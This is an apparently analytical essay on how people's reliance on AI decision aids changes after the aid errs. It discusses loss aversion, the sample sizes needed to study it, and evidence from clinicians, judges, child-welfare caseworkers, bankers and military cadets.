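Estimates made after the explanation need more caution, because the explanation may change them. If d shrinks when the analysis includes these estimates, the explanation probably worked partly by changing beliefs about accuracy. A smaller d wouldn't prove this, since the experimenter did not randomly assign those beliefs.

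λ may also stand in for another trait. Chapman and colleagues found that loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, who might understand explanations better. A short test of numeracy and a questionnaire on need for cognition would help to rule this out.

Volunteers give their own answer before they see the aid's, so their own answer may become their reference point. The experimenter could repeat the study with the aid's answer shown first. If λ works as the theory suggests, people with a high λ should resist the aid in the original version and follow it in the new one. This reversal would be hard to explain by numeracy or general distrust of machines.

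### How many people would it need?

Finding out whether an explanation works better for some people than for others takes many more participants than finding out whether it works on average. With equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level requires about

```
number of people = 31.4 × (SD / difference)²
```

SD is the standard deviation of the share of advice that people follow, and a value of 25 percentage points is a reasonable guess for right advice. Suppose the explanation makes people follow right advice 10 points more often on average, and that this effect grows by 5 points for each standard deviation of λ. It would then be worth 5 points to a person whose λ is one standard deviation below average and 15 points to a person one standard deviation above. That is a large difference, but the experiment would still need far more people to detect it than to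 detect the average effect:

| What the experimenter wants to detect | People who see the miss |
|---|---|
| The average effect of 10 points | 200 |
| The 5-point difference, with λ measured perfectly | 785 |
| The same difference, if half the variation in measured λ is noise | 1,570 |
| The same, if only half of the people offered the explanation read it | 6,280 |

The last row shows why everyone in the explanation group should have to read the explanation. If the explanation were optional, as in Jenkin and colleagues' study, the difference between the groups would be half as large, so the experiment would need four times as many people.

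Wrong advice is harder to study because the aid is wrong on only 8 of the last 40 films. This makes each person's result less precise, so a standard deviation of about 31 points is more realistic. Detecting the same 5-point difference would take about 1,200 people with a perfect measure of λ, or 2,400 with the noisy one. Making the aid wrong more often would reduce the number of people needed, but it would also change how much people ought to rely on the aid. The full experiment needs about 3,600 people, including the third of volunteers who never see the miss.

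Existing studies are much smaller. Han and Ko aimed for at least 280 people, enough to detect a small-to-medium treatment effect, and 194 of their participants saw an error. By the same formula, a study of reliance with 194 people could reliably detect a change in the explanation's effect only if it were at least about 10 points per standard deviation of λ, even with a perfect measure. Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,289 people just to confirm the average effect of transparency on forecasting errors.

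Researchers could save money by measuring λ in a large online panel and inviting only the most and least loss-averse quarters to the main experiment. If λ has a roughly bell-shaped distribution, this would cut the sample in the table from 1,570 people to about 850. But it would leave out the middle half, who may be the only people whose decisions the explanation changes.

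## Do the findings hold for doctors, judges and other professionals?

Most participants in the experiments on errors and explanations were students or online workers. Their decisions affected nobody else, and a mistake usually cost them a few cents or nothing. Professionals make decisions about other people and can be blamed for mistakes. They often never learn what the right decision was, and some have to use the AI even if they don't trust it. Because of these differences, an error could reduce professionals' reliance either more or less than it did in the experiments.

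### Small payments and other people's losses

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed how researchers paid online workers in 97 studies of decisions made with AI. Only 52 of the papers mentioned a bonus. In a study with no bonus, an AI's error can't cause the participant a financial loss. Some bonus schemes deducted money for mistakes. One paid 5 cents for a correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one, so a participant would need a λ of 2.5 to feel the loss as strongly as the gain.

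Only 12 of the 97 papers discussed how payment might have affected their results, and the evidence is mixed. Kaur and colleagues cite a study in which the amount at stake did not change laypeople's trust in a model, though the amounts were all small. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people followed wrong advice less when a correct answer earned them more. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in *Management Science*, reports that in a study by Greiner and colleagues (2025), people estimating Airbnb prices relied more on an algorithm's advice when their pay depended on their performance. Higher stakes can make people check an AI more carefully in one task and follow it more in another, so there is no reason to assume they simply magnify the reaction to an error.

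A professional's mistakes also mainly hurt someone else. The emergency doctor earns the same whether or not she misses a fracture, and a λ measured using bets with her own money may not describe how she weighs harm to a patient. Even if it does, caring more about the patient doesn't give her a reason to favour the aid or her own judgement, because the patient suffers whichever is wrong. Blame can give her a reason, because it can depend on whether she followed the AI.

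### Blame for following and for overruling

Mock jurors blamed radiologists more for missing something that an AI had found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, and 50% did so when an AI had also missed the bleed. Nearly 75% sided with the patient when the AI had found it.

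Verdicts like these could make doctors behave as if they were loss averse. In the earlier testing example, a needless test cost 1 and a missed illness cost 4, so a doctor with λ = 1 ordered the test when she put the chance of illness above 0.20. If the cost of a missed illness comes entirely from the risk of losing a lawsuit, it rises from 4 to about 5.3 when the AI raised the alarm, because jurors then side with the patient about 1.3 times as often. She should then test when the chance of illness is above 1 / (1 + 5.3), or about 0.16. A doctor who feared no lawsuit would do the same if she had λ = 1.3 and treated the AI's recommendation as her reference point.

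The real effect is probably smaller, because most malpractice cases settle out of court and doctors also care about their patients. Even so, loss aversion (λ) measured with coin-flip bets would not predict which doctors responded to the fear of a lawsuit.

It is less clear that agreeing with a mistaken AI protects a radiologist. At most about 270 people read each version of the case, so the gap between 56% and 50% could easily be chance. Telling jurors how often the AI's "clear" results were wrong made more difference. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, this information reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. An accuracy figure could therefore increase a doctor's reliance on the AI, both by raising her own estimate of its accuracy and by making it easier to defend agreeing with its mistakes.

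The order of work also affects how jurors judge a doctor who overrules AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI warning. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% of jurors found a failure in the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

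Hospitals that want to limit their liability have a reason to make radiologists form an opinion before they see the AI's output. That opinion may then become the reference point, in which case loss aversion would make radiologists resist the AI instead of following it. The extra reading also takes time.

None of these jurors considered a radiologist who already knew that the AI had made a similar mistake. If the emergency doctor follows the aid a week after it missed a fracture, and it misses another, a jury might blame her for trusting it. Expecting that blame would make her rely on the aid less after the first error. An explanation that traced the error to underexposed films could give her both a reason to follow the aid on well-exposed ones and a defence for doing so. Participants in laboratory experiments don't need such a defence, so the experiments could underestimate how much explanations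 restore reliance in a hospital.

Fear of blame may also explain how judges in Kentucky reacted to recommendations. Before June 2011, they could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. A new policy then recommended that judges not demand money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright found that lenient decisions for those groups rose by about 50%, although the risk calculation had not changed.

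The policy also required judges to consider the risk ratings, which they had previously used in only about 80% of cases. The estimate of a 30–40% increase in marginal cases accounts for this change. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, whom judges could easily recognise as low risk without an algorithm.

Albright suggests that a judge who follows an algorithm's recommendation can share the blame with its designers if the defendant commits a crime. If so, judges might keep following an algorithm after it makes an error, even if they think less of it, and an explanation would then have little reliance to restore.

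### Errors that professionals never see

The emergency doctor learned about the missed fracture only because the patient came back. Suppose the aid misreads 5 films in 100 and she hears about one of those errors. If she assumes the other 99 readings were correct, she will put its accuracy at 99% instead of 95% and rely on it too much. But the errors she hears about are likely to be serious, since patients with minor injuries may not return. Freel and colleagues found that severe errors reduced trust more than mild ones, so even a few such errors could reduce her trust considerably.

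Judges can learn that they made a mistake when someone they release fails to appear in court, but not when they detain someone who would have appeared. A judge can therefore overrule an algorithm's recommendations to release people for years without seeing any evidence against doing so. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a way to evaluate these decisions despite the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of them did no better than random.

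Professionals may also know too little about their own mistakes. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises an online experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024) with 754 managers who could leave hiring decisions to an algorithm. The share who did so rose from 34% to 50% when they were told how well they had chosen candidates themselves. Similarly, many participants in the first study in *Algorithm Aversion* saw the model's errors but not their own.

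Hospitals could create the same imbalance if they investigated every failure of an AI but rarely checked doctors' own readings. A doctor might then stop using an AI that was more accurate than she was. Feedback on her own accuracy could lead her to use it again, even if nobody explained the AI's error.

### Experience, time and compulsory use

Experts have more reason than students to trust their own judgement, but sometimes they trust it too much. Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. In a field study, Liu and colleagues (2023; also covered in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*) found that ridesharing drivers were less likely to follow an algorithm's advice about where to go if it contradicted their own experience of a place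 at that time of day, or if other drivers were doing something else.

Rejecting advice in such cases can be sensible, because professionals often have information that an algorithm lacks. But it is hard to tell when that information should change the decision. In experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), people gave an algorithm's forecast roughly the same weight whether or not their own information was valuable. They followed it too closely when they knew something important, and not closely enough when they didn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced both mistakes.

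That kind of explanation suits busy professionals because they need to read it only once. Reading a new explanation for every case takes much longer. Suppose the emergency doctor needs 30 seconds to check the aid's explanation of each film. If the aid is wrong on 1 film in 20, each error she could catch takes an average of ten minutes of checking. She may decide this is worthwhile on a quiet morning but not when the waiting room is full, so whether the explanation works could depend on how busy she is.

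Employers can also limit how far reliance falls by requiring professionals to use an AI. People who disliked the model in *Algorithm Aversion* could avoid it completely, but these professionals can only reject its advice case by case, and may need permission to do so. Researchers studying these workplaces need to measure what people do when they disagree with the AI, because the number of people who use it will hardly change.

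### Clinicians given biased advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested explanations much like the shaded patch on the emergency doctor's screen. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and looked at their chest X-rays. They judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

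The clinicians first diagnosed two patients without AI. They then received a standard AI model's advice about three patients and a deliberately biased model's advice about three others. About half of them also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. That model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

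Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI. The advice changed their accuracy as follows:

| Advice | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from biased advice. The 95% confidence interval for their benefit ran from −2.7 to 7.2 percentage points, so they could have undone as much as two-thirds of the harm or made it slightly worse. To catch the mistake, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant and conclude that the advice was unreliable, which is harder than noticing that a path runs through a maze wall.

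These clinicians did not know that some of the advice came from a biased model. The study tested whether an explanation helps professionals spot an error, but not whether it restores their reliance on the AI after they find one.

Explanations also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons, which the 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates as relatively free of bias. The neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the heatmap. The last increase was not significant, and it might have come from seeing the same scans again rather than from the heatmap.

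*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a more favourable result, but the study included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. An explanation that persuaded people to accept any advice would therefore have improved accuracy just as much.

### Caseworkers shown the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study real decisions made with faulty advice. In August 2016, the county gave its child-welfare hotline workers a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would be removed from home or that someone would report the family again. Workers used the score to help decide which families to investigate. Some scores were wrong because the tool sometimes misread a family's records, for example by counting past events as zero, and nobody discovered the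 fault until later.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for reports up to December 2017 and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but about 30% of the rest. Their extra caution seems to have been justified, because after investigating, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

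The workers also resisted scores that were too high. The tool labelled the highest-risk reports "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. Even so, they investigated only 66% of the reports with this label, and 57% of those labelled by mistake.

The workers may not have recognised that the scores were faulty. They could still see the original records and had heard the caller's account. Someone who weighed both the score and this other evidence would investigate more often when the score was too low, without suspecting a fault. The workers did not ignore the tool, though. They investigated 58% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label before the tool was introduced, and 71% afterwards.

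These results are more encouraging than most laboratory findings on wrong advice, possibly because the workers had independent evidence and had learned to do the job without a score. The tool gave no explanations. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing its inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from checking the original records. Their analysis covers more than a year of decisions, but they did not compare reliance before and after workers learned about the fault.

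Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in another county. Teams of about five social workers could look up a risk score for some families but not for others, and had only minutes to discuss each report. The teams didn't have to use the tool, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions when it was available.

Giving the teams access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, even though the teams investigated the same share of families overall and did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that having the score freed them to discuss things it left out, such as recent changes in the family. The researchers estimate that the teams did better with the tool than the tool would have done alone.

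How often people follow an AI can be a poor measure of its value. By that measure, the teams barely relied on the tool, yet it helped them protect children. An explanation that made them follow the score more closely after an error might have done harm.

Grimon and Mills cite several studies in which people overruled algorithms when they should not have, including one of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues (2023). The social workers may have done better because they knew what information the score used and had other information that it lacked.

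### Bankers and their customers

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied both professionals who use an AI and the customers they advise. In September 2021, 27 bankers at a large German savings bank each assessed ten personal loans, first alone and then with an AI's estimate of the default risk. They earned €10 for a correct recommendation on a randomly chosen loan from each round. The AI was a neural network that predicted defaults with 73% accuracy.

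The bankers moved towards the AI's assessments without simply copying them, and 70% of their final recommendations matched what the AI would have recommended. Overall, the bankers' final recommendations were about as accurate as the AI's, with a difference of 3 percentage points in the AI's favour that was not significant (p = 0.23).

The researchers then offered the loans as investments to customers at two branches. Customers had €100 to invest in each loan, made a decision, received advice and decided again. For the four loans on which the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, final decisions matched the advice 68% of the time when it came from an AI alone and 79% when it came from a banker working with an AI. Customers followed the advice about as closely when they heard only about the banker.

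The banker's involvement mattered more for riskier loans. A follow-up experiment suggests that it made people more comfortable with the advice, but not that they thought the advice more accurate. Learning about accuracy does not account for that effect well, and neither do explanations, because customers did not get any. An organisation that wants people to return to an AI after a mistake might therefore do better to have a person check its advice and take responsibility for it. But this experiment can't show whether that would work, because customers did not learn how any of the advice had turned out until the end, unlike the players in the lemonade-stand game.

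### Military cadets

The 236 West Point participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* were students training to become officers, so the paper is only sometimes relevant to claims about soldiers. They had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each picture of an aircraft as friendly or hostile, and then usually saw advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries who had also attended university.

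In the easier rounds with AI advice, the researchers counted cadets as rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably exaggerate underreliance, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice, and to count keeping that answer as rejecting it. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had it. The analysis covers 516, which is nearly all of them. The first answer could have matched the advice in many of these rounds, because cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice.

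The results for wrong advice are easier to interpret, because participants had to change their answers to follow it. The researchers estimate that cadets followed the AI's wrong advice 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public. Cadets also responded more to evidence about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they read that it had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The public reacted about equally to both descriptions.

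Military training might explain these differences, but the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the cadets had three more years to get used to AI. They also already knew more about AI.

### Which laboratory results carry over?

The studies of professionals differ in what they can show about recovery after an error:

| Study | People and AI system | Did users know of an error? | Did explanations vary? | Did researchers follow reliance over time? |
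|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Clinicians; image models, 2022–23 | No | Yes | No |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Hotline workers; risk score, 2016–17 | No | No | Yes, but not after a known error |
| Grimon and Mills | Social workers; simple statistical model | Not as part of the trial | No | They followed children's outcomes |
| Albright | Judges; risk ratings, 2011–13 | Not as part of the study | No | Yes, around a change of policy |
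| Yang and colleagues | Bankers and customers; neural network, 2021 | No | No | Only before and after advice |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | Cadets; simulated advice, 2025 | No | No | No |

None of these systems resembles the language models that many professionals now use. The early risk scores came without any argument for their conclusions. Language models may make fewer mistakes and give more fluent explanations, which could make their remaining mistakes harder to notice.

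The laboratory finding with the clearest support among professionals is that an explanation does not reliably protect people from wrong advice. It did not reliably protect clinicians using biased models or the laypeople in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. But professionals can benefit when they know what to look for. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which loan evaluators worked with an algorithm that showed its reasoning only in some conditions. In every condition, the evaluators and the algorithm did better together than either did alone. The benefit grew when evaluators noticed inconsistencies in the algorithm's output and used them to decide when to overrule it.

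Overreliance on wrong advice is less consistent. It was a serious problem for the clinicians, but the hotline workers often overrode wrong scores, even when this required a supervisor's approval. The difference may depend more on whether people have good evidence of their own than on whether they are professionals. The hotline workers had the family's records and the caller's account, whereas a clinician with an ambiguous X-ray may have little else to go on. If so, laboratory tasks in which participants know only what is on the screen are a better guide to professions where people have little evidence of their own.

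The sharp fall in reliance after people see an algorithm fail is largely untested in professional work. Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment with doctors comes closest, because the doctors saw the AI's mistakes as they went along. But the patients were hypothetical, and the doctors faced no risk of being sued.

A fault like the one in Allegheny County would allow a better test. Suppose a group of hospitals discovers that its X-ray aid misses fractures on underexposed films. The group has to warn every doctor, and each warning would include the missed fractures and the aid's overall accuracy. But the group could randomly choose which hospitals' doctors are also told which films cause the problem.

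Researchers could then track how often doctors accept the aid's advice on each kind of film over the next few months. They would need an independent reading of a sample of films, because the hospital's own records would miss some of the errors. If the doctors had also completed coin-flip bets beforehand to measure their loss aversion, researchers could use the same data to test whether it predicts who returns to the aid when errors harm patients and doctors are blamed for them.
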